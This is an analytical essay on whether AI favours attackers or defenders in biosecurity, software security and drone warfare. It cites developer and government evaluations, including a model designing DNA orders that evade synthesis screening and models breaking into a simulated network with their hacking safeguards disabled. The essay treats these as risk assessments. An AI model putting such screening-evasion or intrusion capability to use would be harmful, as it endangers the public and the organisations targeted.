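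Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as possibly able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. It wrote that the model's predecessor, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. A developer evaluating its own product has reasons to be lenient, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls for larger human trials and independent assessments.

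Some developers measure only how much more their model helps users than existing models do. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared how much Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result. Even a sound comparison of this kind can mislead, because small increases from one model to the next can add up to a large one, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

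Evidence from real use of AI is limited, but it concerns trained people. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons work (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The company described five cases. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no law guards against such use.

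### Screening, detection and vaccines

Bengio and colleagues report a tentative finding, from a single RAND paper, that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The reasoning is plausible, since an attacker needs to succeed only once while defenders have to protect everyone. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) make a similar argument about AI in general in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They treat society, rather than a rival state, as the defender and argue that exploiting one weakness usually takes less coordination than fixing all of them.

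Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent attacks by screening requests for dangerous sequences and checking who their customers are. AI may weaken this defence. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design orders that would evade screening and still work, the model met every criterion for one target out of ten. The company doubts that such scores predict success in a real laboratory. Specialised biological AI tools are another gap, since only 3 percent of the 375 in a survey cited by Bengio and colleagues had any safeguards.

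Detection and treatment limit the damage once an attack has begun. AI could help by spotting unusual outbreaks sooner and speeding up the design of drugs and vaccines, but design is often not the slowest step. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020. American regulators authorised it in December, after trials, and most of the world's population waited longer. Cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of protective equipment avoid part of this delay because they work against many diseases.

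One of Anthropic's exercises gives direct evidence that AI can help defenders. Five biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said the task would have been impossible without the model. Nobody has tested whether the plans would protect a harvest. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well most protective measures would work against AI-enabled threats.

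### What treaties can do about small groups

Arms control restrains governments because each has something to lose if the deal collapses, but a sect or a lone scientist is not part of the deal. Even if the 2001 protocol had passed and every government had obeyed it, inspectors visiting declared sites would probably not have found a small group in a rented laboratory.

A policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred. Companies that sell DNA or run AI models can therefore act against small groups in ways that diplomats can't. Giving defenders early access to new models is another option.

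States still matter because they can agree to police their own territory. The Convention already obliges them to ban biological weapons at home, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires all states to keep such weapons from terrorists. Ending state programmes also leaves fewer people who know how to make the weapons and smaller stocks that someone could steal. But the protection is only as good as enforcement in the most careless country, and a dangerous AI model that anyone can download is available in every country.

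The theory predicts that states will struggle to limit a technology that is easy to hide and has many civilian uses. Contrary to that prediction, states agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972. Verification proved as difficult as the theory predicts, since the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale and an attempt to add inspections failed. The expectation that states will show restraint with destructive weapons when the victim can retaliate fits the American decision to rely on nuclear weapons instead of biological ones, but the threat of retaliation is less likely to deter small groups that have nothing to lose.

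## Software attacks: how the balance moves as AI makes flaws cheaper to find

A new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, but a software company can sometimes write a fix for a flaw and send it to millions of computers within days. This gives defenders a good reason to look for flaws before attackers find them. AI is making the search easier for both sides. Whether this helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on how many of the flaws the two sides already find.

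A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do things the owner never intended, such as reading private files. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the defenders don't. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, used four zero days.

### When both sides search harder

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the offence-defence balance changes as both sides spend more. Some definitions instead treat the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat a defender's $1 million, it needs $6 million to beat $2 million. But the ratio can change with spending. For example, a wall along half of a country's border is nearly useless because an attacker can walk round it, so building the second half adds far more protection than building the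 first.

The balance between attack and defense can be measured using a contest success function, E[S] = F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments. A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is the attacker's success. One measure is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of investments, such as equal spending. The other is D divided by the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of expected success. Either measure can rise or fall as D grows.

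For software, A and D are the effort each side puts into finding flaws, and S is the number of zero days the attacker ends up with. The model assumes that a system has N flaws, that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left, and that what one side finds has no connection with what the other finds. The formula is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker's expected number of zero days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of flaws the defender has missed. If both sides invest the same amount, I, and I is no more than the total number of flaws, N, the expected number is I(N − I)/N. With 10 flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days when each side invests one unit, 2.5 when each invests five, 0.9 again at nine, and none at ten.

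The second measure gives the same curve if the attacker wants one zero day. If the defender invests five units, the attacker needs to invest two, a defender-to-attacker ratio of 2.5. If the defender invests nine, the attacker needs ten, a ratio of 0.9. If the defender invests more than nine, the attacker can't expect to find even one zero day, however much it invests.

When attackers and defenders both put little effort into searching for software flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use most of what they find. When both search intensively, defenders miss few flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. If AI makes each hour of searching more productive, it has the same effect as more investment by both sides.

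A simplified version of the model shows how long the attacker's advantage can last. In it, a system has 10 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender misses is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of zero days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
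| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

Large programs have far more than 10 flaws. With 1,000 flaws, an attacker would still expect about 10 zero days against a defender who finds 99 percent of them, and would almost certainly have at least one. Both sides would have to find 99.99 percent before the attacker's chance of having one fell to about 10 percent. If one flaw is enough to get in, the balance turns in favour of defence only when both sides find nearly all the flaws.

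Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land war. In their example, a front has 10 points with room for one unit of troops each, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender spreads its army evenly and the attacker concentrates its own. Their equation implies that 0.8 units break through when each army has one unit, 1.2 when each has two or three, and none when each has five. Armies big enough to man a continuous line, like those in France by the end of 1914, therefore tend to get stuck.

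In missile attacks on a ship, by contrast, more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors would get in each other's way before they could cover every path to the ship. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its missile, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce two hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20. The paper's equation for this case omits a division by the number of interceptors per missile, so with two per missile it gives twice as many hits as the formula it comes from. Correcting the error doesn't change the conclusion, since hits still rise in proportion to the number of missiles.

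### Patches, new code and stolen passwords

Finding a flaw protects an organisation only once it installs the fix, called a patch. Let q be the chance that it does so before an attacker uses the flaw. If there are N flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, the attacker has on average N × p(1 − pq) usable flaws. With 10 flaws, p at 99 percent and q at 80 percent, the attacker has about two usable flaws on average and a 90 percent chance of at least one. That chance would be 9 percent if everyone patched in time. If q is one half or less, better searching by both sides always helps the attacker, however high p already is.

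Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in its annual report that even state-linked hackers often break into systems through flaws that already have a patch (reported in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Suppose instead that a company releases an update every month with 10 new flaws, and each side finds 90 percent of them. The attacker gains 0.9 zero days a month, or about 11 a year, even if the defender finds nearly all of them a month later. Searching the code before release shortens the time a flaw is exposed, but it doesn't remove the flaws the company misses. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defence wins in the long run only if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones are added.

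Unequal access to AI can matter more than either of these. If a program has 10 flaws, and the defender finds 90 percent of them while the attacker finds 50 percent, the attacker ends up with 0.5 zero days on average. If they swap tools, the attacker gets 4.5. The main argument for releasing new models in stages is that it gives defenders a head start, but that head start is short. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to match the hacking ability of late 2026's best models during 2027. A small clinic that has never searched its own systems for flaws could still be an easy target for an attacker with last year's model.

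Another of the model's assumptions probably favours the attacker too much. If both sides use the same few AI models, they may tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, where they find exactly the same ones, the attacker has no zero days. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think that automation could help defenders even early on, and they call its short-term effect ambiguous.

Finally, an intruder with a stolen password may not need a software flaw. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that several AI models got into real companies' systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as passwords or keys that were already exposed. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of holding a working password, the 9 percent in the table rises to 28 percent, and defenders cannot bring it below 20 percent by searching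 for flaws.

### Skill, organisation and more than one balance

These gaps in the model have a lot to do with how well people run their computers. Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, centred her argument on this in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). She thinks the balance depends on which two organisations face each other and what each is trying to do, so general claims that software favours the attacker are misguided. For each side, she subtracts the cost of an operation from its value. The cost depends mainly on whether the organisation has the skills to manage complicated technology efficiently.

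In her view, attackers have succeeded mostly because defenders manage their systems badly and because attackers often have simpler goals. When the goal is a precise physical effect, attack can be very expensive. She estimates that Stuxnet cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But both sides probably valued the outcome at about a hundred times what they spent, so cost probably didn't determine what either did. This is a problem for any theory that expects states to attack when attacking is cheap.

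AI can supply some of the skill in Slayton's account, but it can't easily supply the organisation. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in a September 2026 blog post that this favours attackers. He cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds and can usually try again if it fails, whereas a defender's AI often gets no such signal and works on systems that people are using. A bad patch can shut down a company's network as thoroughly as an attack would, so a person has to weigh each change and answer for it.

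Chismon's argument is strongest for changes to live systems. It is weaker for a developer checking code before release, when a mistake does little harm and a test can often show whether a flaw is real. Defenders can also start with actions that are easy to undo. The NCSC suggests judging each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. However, Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make defensive AI safe enough to act alone.

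In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) doubts that it is worth looking for a single offence-defence balance. The phrase can refer to how likely states are to attack, what attack and defence cost, how much damage attacks do, how much influence a threat buys, or how much effort people put into protecting themselves. These can move in different directions. For example, a small country might gain influence over a large one by threatening its many digital targets, while the number of attacks falls. Even cost is highly uncertain. Lohn and his colleagues once found cost estimates for offensive operations that differed by a factor of a million.

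Lohn collected nine arguments from earlier writing that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Some seem to contradict each other but apply to different systems. For example, one is that an attacker needs only one success, and another is that an attacker must get through every defence. If a network has 10 separate entrances and each has a 10 percent chance of being open, an attacker gets in 65 percent of the time. If it has three barriers in a row and each has a 10 percent chance of failing, an attacker gets through one time in a thousand. Which argument applies depends on how the defender built the network. Lohn counts this as an advantage for defenders, who, unlike most armies, can redesign the terrain they fight on.

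He then worked through these arguments and 48 others about the nature of conflict between hackers, and listed 44 ways AI might change them. Some of these changes favour attackers and others favour defenders, and he does not estimate their net effect. He calls the assessments preliminary, and argues that the useful question is which way AI is pushing the balance and how policy could push it towards defence. A government can act on this advice, but the approach makes the theory harder to test, because almost any outcome would fit some of the effects he lists.

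### What happened in 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. They said AI was already making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, and they expected it to improve defence "over time", which is the same order of events as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. They also warned that AI was shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is used in an attack. Most of their advice was old, such as patching faster, replacing outdated systems and limiting who has access to what.

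Software companies then issued patches at record rates. By November, major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. But experts had seen no comparable rise in attacks by September, or by 3 November, when the NCSC published its annual report.

At least three things could explain why no rise in attacks has been seen. Patches may be arriving before attackers can use the flaws. Attackers may be slow to adopt AI, or unable to get the best models. Or attacks may be rising unnoticed, since spies in particular try to avoid detection. The number of patches isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. A thousand fixes would cover most of 1,500 flaws but only 2 percent of 50,000.

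Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that Britain faced a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. He blamed old weaknesses that attackers can now find at scale, and said AI had not created new ways to attack. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, likewise predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals. Yet the agency also thinks defenders will keep a "structural advantage", provided they invest, because they own the systems and can monitor and change them. Chismon's September post had stressed that attackers can use AI much more freely than defenders. The two positions are compatible if attackers benefit sooner and defenders benefit more in the end.

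The strongest evidence that attacks are getting easier came on 1 December, from tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a better-protected network, Zero Energy, and this time did not deliberately leave a way in. It tested three OpenAI models with their safeguards against hacking switched off.

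| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. At $168 each, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 such attacks. Zero Energy had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI had expected it to last much longer. The models also formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

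No defenders were watching the test network or responding, it was smaller than most companies' networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The test therefore measures whether a model can find a way through, not whether it could do so unnoticed. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day, the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British companies' networks, especially those that lack basic protections. It asked organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours instead of days.

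### HAWK: a flaw that nobody had to patch

The 2026 case most favorable to defenders came from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves where it came from. HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme for checking that a message or program is authentic, had reached the third round of a process run by NIST, the American standards agency. Its designers, who included researchers in Leiden and Amsterdam, meant it to withstand future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

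On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the company's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 and halved the scheme's key strength. Key strength is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack, so halving a strength of 128 bits makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

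Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so nobody had to install a patch. In the model's terms, the defenders searched before release and q was 100 percent. Cryptography suits defenders unusually well in this respect because designers publish their schemes and invite others to break them for years before anyone relies on them, which few companies do with their ordinary software.

A flaw in a scheme already in use would be much harder to deal with. *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December Claude found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two current standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack is far from practical, and the standards remain secure. If it had been practical, every product that relied on them would have needed a replacement, and each organisation would have stayed exposed until it switched.

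The HAWK example also shows only what defenders found. A criminal or spy agency that broke a scheme would have good reason to keep it secret, so public discoveries may make defenders look more successful than they are.

### A passing advantage or a lasting one

Attackers' gains from AI could be temporary. The patches of 2026 may be the start of a long clean-up in which defenders work through decades of accumulated mistakes, developers check new code before releasing it, and attackers eventually run short of flaws. AI can also help defenders after an intruder gets in. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, covers faster detection and automated response as well as making systems harder to attack. Some early evidence comes from the British government, which planned a four-week trial of AI for finding weaknesses in its own networks, then expanded it to live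 systems, where the AI found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical.

On the other reading, attackers keep their advantage because defenders have more trouble fixing flaws than finding them. Hospitals, councils and small firms run old systems that they can't easily switch off or replace. They patch late because patching is risky and costs money, and AI does little to change either. Each new model would then make attacks easier while most of the same flaws stayed unpatched. The large technology companies could become very secure at the same time, so average security might improve while the weakest organisations became less secure.

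A third possibility is that the balance between attackers and defenders barely changes. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that huge advances in technology have seldom given either side a lasting advantage, because both adopt the new tools. He points out that computers have become vastly cheaper and more connected without a collapse in security, and that death rates in war have risen and fallen over the centuries without tracking the power of weapons. The lack of a rise in attacks in 2026 fits his view.

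But outcomes can stay stable while the balance shifts. Losses may stay level because defenders are spending more to keep them there, and death rates in war depend on how often states fight as well as on their weapons. The balance can also shift and then return to where it started. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the attacker has 0.9 zero days both when each side finds 10 percent of the flaws and when each finds 90 percent. Someone who measured only at those two points would miss that the number nearly tripled in between.

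A rise in attacks during 2027 would not settle the question either, since the first two readings both predict one. Estimating how many flaws remain would provide better evidence. Suppose one team finds 80 flaws in a program, another finds 70, and 56 are on both lists. The second team found 70 percent of the first team's flaws, so if the searches were independent, it probably found about 70 percent of all the flaws. That puts the estimated total at 100, with six still unknown. If only seven were on both lists, the estimated total would be 800, with more than 650 unknown. Two teams using the same AI model would tend to find the same flaws for that reason alone, which would make the estimate too low and the program look safer than it is.

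| Measurement | If the attackers' advantage is passing | If it is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between independent searches of the same code | Rises towards 100 percent | Stays low as new code adds new flaws |
| Serious flaws found per hour of searching old, stable code | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Time organisations take to install a patch, compared with the time attackers take to use the flaw | Patching becomes faster, even in slow organisations | Attackers stay faster |
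| Delay before attackers get a model as good as the defenders' | Longer than patching takes | Shorter than patching takes |
| Successful break-ins per organisation, by size and method | Fall, including in small organisations | Stay high, or shift from flaws to stolen passwords |

Public reports in 2026 mostly counted patches and incidents, which say little about any of these except the last.

It is also unclear how an advantage for attackers would affect relations between states. Garfinkel and Dafoe take no position. Lohn cites Jervis and the security scholar Jason Healey, who suggest that hacking can work as a "pressure release valve" because it lets governments hurt each other without going to war. Easier attacks might then lead to constant spying and sabotage more than to first strikes. Governments are still investing heavily. Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of a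 national network of defensive AI agents and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across the economy. The NCSC expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their hacking by 2028.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts that making software flaws cheaper to find will help attackers first and defenders later. By the end of 2026, tests showed that AI had made attacks much cheaper, but experts had not seen a matching rise in real attacks. The predicted advantage for attackers is therefore unconfirmed, and it is too early to judge whether defenders will benefit later.

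## Military drones: disputed balance and civilian parts

The war in Ukraine provides much better evidence on the offence-defence balance than hacking does. Both armies publish figures for the drones they shoot down, whereas nobody can reliably count successful hacks. However, most of the figures come from governments at war. A drone is an aircraft or boat with no crew on board. Some follow a preset route, people steer others by radio, and a growing number use AI for part of the journey.

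As Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio implies, the balance depends on what the attacker wants to achieve.

| Attacker's goal | Attacker's equipment | Defender's equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Taking ground | Tank, several million dollars | Small attack drone steered by live video, about $500 |
| Striking far behind the front | Ukraine's Hornet drone, about $6,000; Russia's Shahed drone, $20,000 to $50,000 | Interceptor drone, a few thousand dollars; Patriot missile, about $4 million |
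| Sinking ships or stopping trade | Sea drone, about $250,000 | Naval air-defence missile, about $2 million (against flying drones) |

The Hornet's price comes from *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The other prices are rough, widely published estimates.

### Taking ground

In the opening advances of 2022, armies in Ukraine moved 3,000 to more than 7,000 metres a day. CSIS calculates that the main Russian offensives of early 2026 averaged 50 to 90 metres a day, about the pace of the Battle of the Somme. Drones monitor a zone 20 to 40 kilometres wide around the front. Russia sends soldiers into it in groups of up to half a dozen, and drones find and hit many of them on the way. For much of the war, Russia had two or three casualties (killed, wounded or missing) for each Ukrainian casualty. In the first half of 2026 the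 ratio was probably nearly eight to one, and CSIS attributes the change largely to drones.

Ukraine's most successful attack of early 2026 also advanced only about 90 metres a day, which suggests that the advantage belongs to whichever side is defending, and not simply to the army with better drones. Drones only partly explain this advantage, because minefields, trenches and artillery had already stopped Ukraine's big offensive in 2023, when both sides had far fewer drones.

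The front moved even less in the autumn. Russia had taken about 4,831 square kilometres in 2025, or roughly 400 a month, according to CSIS figures reported by UNITED24 Media. In October 2026 it lost 27 square kilometres more than it gained, according to Institute for the Study of War figures published by Radio Svoboda. For November, the institute put Russia's net gain at just under 20 square kilometres (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026, *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*). *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) gives a conflicting count, in which Ukraine regained 88 square kilometres and Russia lost ground overall.

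Ukraine's general staff estimated that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in November. This estimate comes from one side in the war and is about twice CSIS's monthly figure for early 2026. But even half the Ukrainian estimate would mean about 1,700 Russian casualties for each square kilometre of net gain. Saillofest (2026), in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an*, finds that since January 2025 Russia has tended to gain less ground in months when it lost more men.

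The defender's advantage has not brought peace. Russia keeps attacking despite enormous losses, and the same advantage makes it hard for Ukraine to retake the fifth of its territory that Russia holds.

### Striking deep behind the lines

Cheap drones make it much easier to cause damage far from the front. Ukraine has used drones and missiles against refineries, railways, factories and air bases, one of them more than 6,000 kilometres from Kyiv. CSIS concludes that these strikes have caused petrol shortages and disrupted supplies but have not crippled Russia's ability to fight.

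The attacker can afford heavy losses. If only one Hornet in ten destroys a lorry worth $100,000, Ukraine spends $60,000 on drones for each lorry. Russia's defence ministry says it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November (Owl Insight, 2026, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*). The ministry doesn't publish how many Ukraine launched, so nobody can calculate the loss rate from its figures. About 1,760 drones got through if Russia stopped 90 percent, or about 830 if it stopped 95 percent.

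### Protecting cities and ships

The balance over Ukraine's cities shifted several times in 2026. In the spring Ukraine began using interceptor drones on a large scale, and Russia's attacks declined after a peak in May. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, and the jet versions are at least twice as fast. If radar detects a drone 30 kilometres away, defenders have ten minutes to stop a propeller-driven one and at most five to stop a jet.

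In October Ukraine shot down 89 percent of conventional Shaheds but only 66 percent of jet-powered ones, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. About 1,600 of the 6,473 Shaheds got through. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet-powered drones shot down, which implies that well over 1,300 jet-powered drones got through. The headline's 8,000 includes decoys and reconnaissance drones, so it is a poor measure of how well cities were protected.

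These rates show why Russia switched. In October, 11 of every 100 conventional drones got through, compared with 34 of every 100 jets. A jet could therefore cost three times as much and still deliver as many hits per dollar. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in one week of late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jets and stopped 91 percent of the others. At those rates, a jet is worth only about two and a half times the price of a conventional drone.

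By early December, Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones, according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi. He called the rest "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop. Ukraine intercepted 8 percent of them between September and November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Ukraine has few Patriot missiles, and each one costs about a hundred times as much as a Shahed, so using them against drones would be wasteful even if they never missed.

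At sea, drones have helped Ukraine, which has almost no navy, drive off Russia's much larger one. Ukrainian missiles sank Russia's Black Sea flagship in 2022, and sea drones later sank a patrol ship worth tens of millions of dollars. Russia moved many of its warships to ports farther away, and CSIS judges that Ukrainian strikes have largely taken its navy out of the war. Although these strikes were attacks, they protected Ukraine's coast and grain exports.

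American warships in the Red Sea did better against Yemen's Houthi movement. They shot down drones with missiles costing about $2 million each, and the Houthis sank none of the warships. Merchant ships had no such defences. Two sank in 2024, one of them after a sea drone hit it. Many shipping companies sent their vessels round Africa because the navy could not make the Red Sea route safe enough for trade.

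### What AI adds

Much of the demand for AI in drones comes from jamming. A jammer blocks a drone's radio link with noise, often close to the target, where the pilot most needs the link. With AI, the pilot can mark a target on the screen and let a small neural network on the drone track it across video frames. The drone then steers itself for the last part of the flight without a signal. On longer flights, software can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images instead of using satellite signals. Some drones avoid jamming without AI by trailing an optical fibre, but the fibre limits their range.

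Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10-20 percent to 70-80 percent. At $500 a drone and a 15 percent success rate, each hit costs about $3,300. If guidance adds $200 to the price and raises the success rate to 75 percent, a hit costs about $930.

The Hornet uses AI for more of the mission. It searches live video for Russian targets, tries to recognise decoys by their shape, surface and heat, and guides itself in the final phase. In 2025 some Ukrainian units also used software from the company Swarmer to coordinate small groups of drones, typically three. After a person chose the target, the drones worked out when each should strike.

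### Fighting at machine speed

Each of these steps saves time, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. The pressure to skip that approval is strongest in air defence. Russia launched 707 drones on the heaviest night of November, according to Owl Insight, and a defender that needs a person to guide every interceptor can run out of operators while it still has interceptors left.

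In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, warned that this could lead to a "flash war", in which two sides' automated systems react to each other and escalate before anyone can step in. He based the idea on the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down by about 9 percent within minutes. Stock exchanges now pause trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but there is no authority above rival states that could do the same in a war.

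Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, raise a related worry about small wars that draw in great powers. They note that Cold War leaders often had hours to decide, and that their allies' slowness or disobedience sometimes gave them room to back down. In their model, the chance that a small war becomes a great-power war is the product of three chances: that great powers get involved on opposing sides, that this creates pressure to escalate, and that attempts to calm things down fail. The paper gives no estimates, but if the three chances were, for example, 10, 5 and 10 percent, the risk would be 1 in 2,000. If faster weapons left less time for diplomacy and attempts to calm things down failed 20 percent of the time, the risk would double to 1 in 1,000.

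Some experts doubt that armed forces will hand over decisions so readily. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports interviews in which national security experts warned that AI could shorten the time for decisions. But Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, argued that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. The need to absorb AI may slow its adoption in peacetime, but that is less reassuring in a long war, since Russia and Ukraine have each needed only months to put new types of drone into mass use.

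Another reply is that since around 1980 ships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and none has started a war. These guns protect a small area against objects that are almost certainly hostile. But automation can fail badly even in a narrow defensive role. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

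Governments can also automate the last seconds of an interception while keeping people in charge of larger decisions. The reported talks between Russia, China and the United States on restricting AI in their nuclear arsenals are an attempt to keep people in charge where a mistake would be worst. The war in Ukraine can't settle the argument about flash wars, because a flash war would begin between states at peace, and Russia and Ukraine were at war before either used much AI.

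### Parts from shops and autonomy in software

Military drones have low distinguishability and high integration, the combination with the worst prospects for arms control. Many of their motors, cameras and batteries are also used in drones for filming, farming or racing, and a small drone becomes a weapon when someone attaches an explosive. Harasym and colleagues cite a report that a Chinese state-owned company supplied Russia with 46 tonnes of raw materials for the carbon fibre in Russian drones. Carbon fibre is also used in bicycles and wind turbines.

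The AI in these drones is just as ordinary. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's targeting models are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. They run on the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots and cameras that is roughly 14 times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip. Limits on the largest AI models or the most powerful chips would not affect these drones. Gupta and Reddie also describe a Chinese-made dataset for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers.

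Export rules based on size have a similar gap. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an agreement among 35 countries to limit exports of missiles and drones. Its strictest rules cover drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A Shahed flies much farther than that, but its warhead weighs less than 100 kilograms, so those rules don't cover it.

Armed groups can use the same parts. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They add that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far.

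Autonomy is even harder to inspect than the drone itself. Two physically identical drones can be programmed differently, one to wait for a person's approval before attacking and the other to attack on its own, and a software update can quickly turn the first into the second. An inspector could read the code, but would then also learn how the drone recognises targets and how to fool it. Records of who approved each strike would reveal less, but the state under suspicion would keep those records itself.

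### The talks in Geneva

The United Nations describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States have discussed limits on them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

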